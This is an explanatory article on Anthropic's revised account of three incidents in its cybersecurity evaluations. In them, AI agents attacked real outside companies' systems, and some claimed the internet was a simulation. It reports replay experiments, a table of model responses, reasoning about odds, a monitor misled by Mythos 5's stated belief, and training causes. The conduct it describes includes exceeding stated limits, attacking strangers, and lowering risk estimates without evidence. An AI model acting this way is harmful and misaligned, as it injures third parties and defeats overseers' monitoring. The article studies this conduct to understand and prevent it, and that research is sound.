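Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three incidents the company found as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after further experiments. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic is assessing its own models here, but the revised account is less flattering to them than the first. The company has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation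 that evaluates AI models.

### Bad instructions, false beliefs or disregard

The acts could have three explanations. The agents may have been pursuing a badly specified goal, trying anything that might produce the flag and had not been ruled out. They may have believed the systems were part of the exercise. Or they may have been willing to go ahead even if outsiders were harmed.

Each explanation implies a different response to new information. If the goal was badly specified, the agent should stop once it knows the limits. If it wrongly believed the target was not real, it should stop when it sees good evidence that the target is real. An agent that disregards limits would carry on even after accepting that the target might be real.

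Anthropic tested this by returning to points in the logs, editing what the model saw, and letting it continue from there.

| Change | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the target is real | Acknowledged the possibility in 88% of replays at one point, up from 11%, but acted as before | Not directly comparable | No effect (it already thought so) |
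| A flat statement that the target is real | Gave up that route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated one | Stopped every time | Not reported |
| A notice on the target's site that access is forbidden | Not reported | Not reported | Went on in 23% of replays instead of 69% |
| An instruction that outside systems are off limits | Stopped in 90% of replays | Similar pattern | Stopped every time |

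Opus 4.7 fits the first explanation best. It knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, because it could reach the company from the exercise and the name matched. Its behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission, but not evidence about whether the company was real. The instructions were incomplete, and the model was careless about what they left out. It almost never asked whether it had permission, and when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had.

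The internal research model is the clearest example of a model acting on a false belief. It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In replays that replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. Even with the real name, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck. In a separate experiment, Anthropic restarted the model from the point where its target had shut down and offered it a way to abandon the broken task without penalty. It took the offer every time.

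The case for disregard is strongest for Mythos 5. More evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote but not its actions. The instruction about limits also lost its effect quickly. 90% of replays stopped when it came immediately before the action, but only 40% did when it came three turns before. Telling the model directly that the target was real did change its behaviour, though, so it wasn't indifferent to whether the target was real.

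Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the original run, without the context. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly said so for only 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original model, which had good reason for doubt because its prompt said there was no internet. Suppose it gave that statement a 1% chance of being wrong. One sign that is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation raises the chance to only 4%, so dismissing it is reasonable. Four such signs, if independent, raise it to 72%. The signs in the run were not fully independent, because a simulation good enough to fake one might fake them all. Even so, the model saw far more than four and never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet.

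Even a sincere but mistaken belief that the target is probably simulated would not fully excuse going ahead, because acting on that belief can still be reckless. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 2% or less without any new evidence. Suppose the action gains one flag if the target is simulated and harms an outsider if it is real. At a 5% chance that it is real, going ahead is worthwhile only if the harm counts for less than 19 flags (0.95/0.05).

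The acts were not obviously good strategy even for the goal as written. Opus 4.7 and the internal model attacked strangers' systems that did not contain the flag, which made sense only if the model falsely believed they might. In those incidents, a badly specified goal explains why nothing ruled out the attack, but not why the model thought it would help.

The replays are limited evidence because they begin partway through a run, after the model has committed to a course of action, and because a language model graded most of the answers. Anthropic also looked for signs of unspoken doubt in the models' internal activity, but calls the results inconclusive. The models' own explanations are particularly weak evidence. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not, because the monitor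 also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of such a test that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Because the limits were explicit, missing instructions can't explain these actions, but the software running the test also actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake.

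Training may explain some of the difference between models. Anthropic excluded a set of impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure from Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made models lazy. It now considers excluding them a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such training showed less biased reasoning, averaging 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

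A better experiment would vary three things independently from the start of a run: whether the prompt states the limits, how real the outside systems look, and whether the agent can quit without penalty. Making the simulation convincing would be difficult. If a model identifies it as fake and attacks, the experimenter still doesn't know what the model would do to a real company, and testing that on a real company would be irresponsible.
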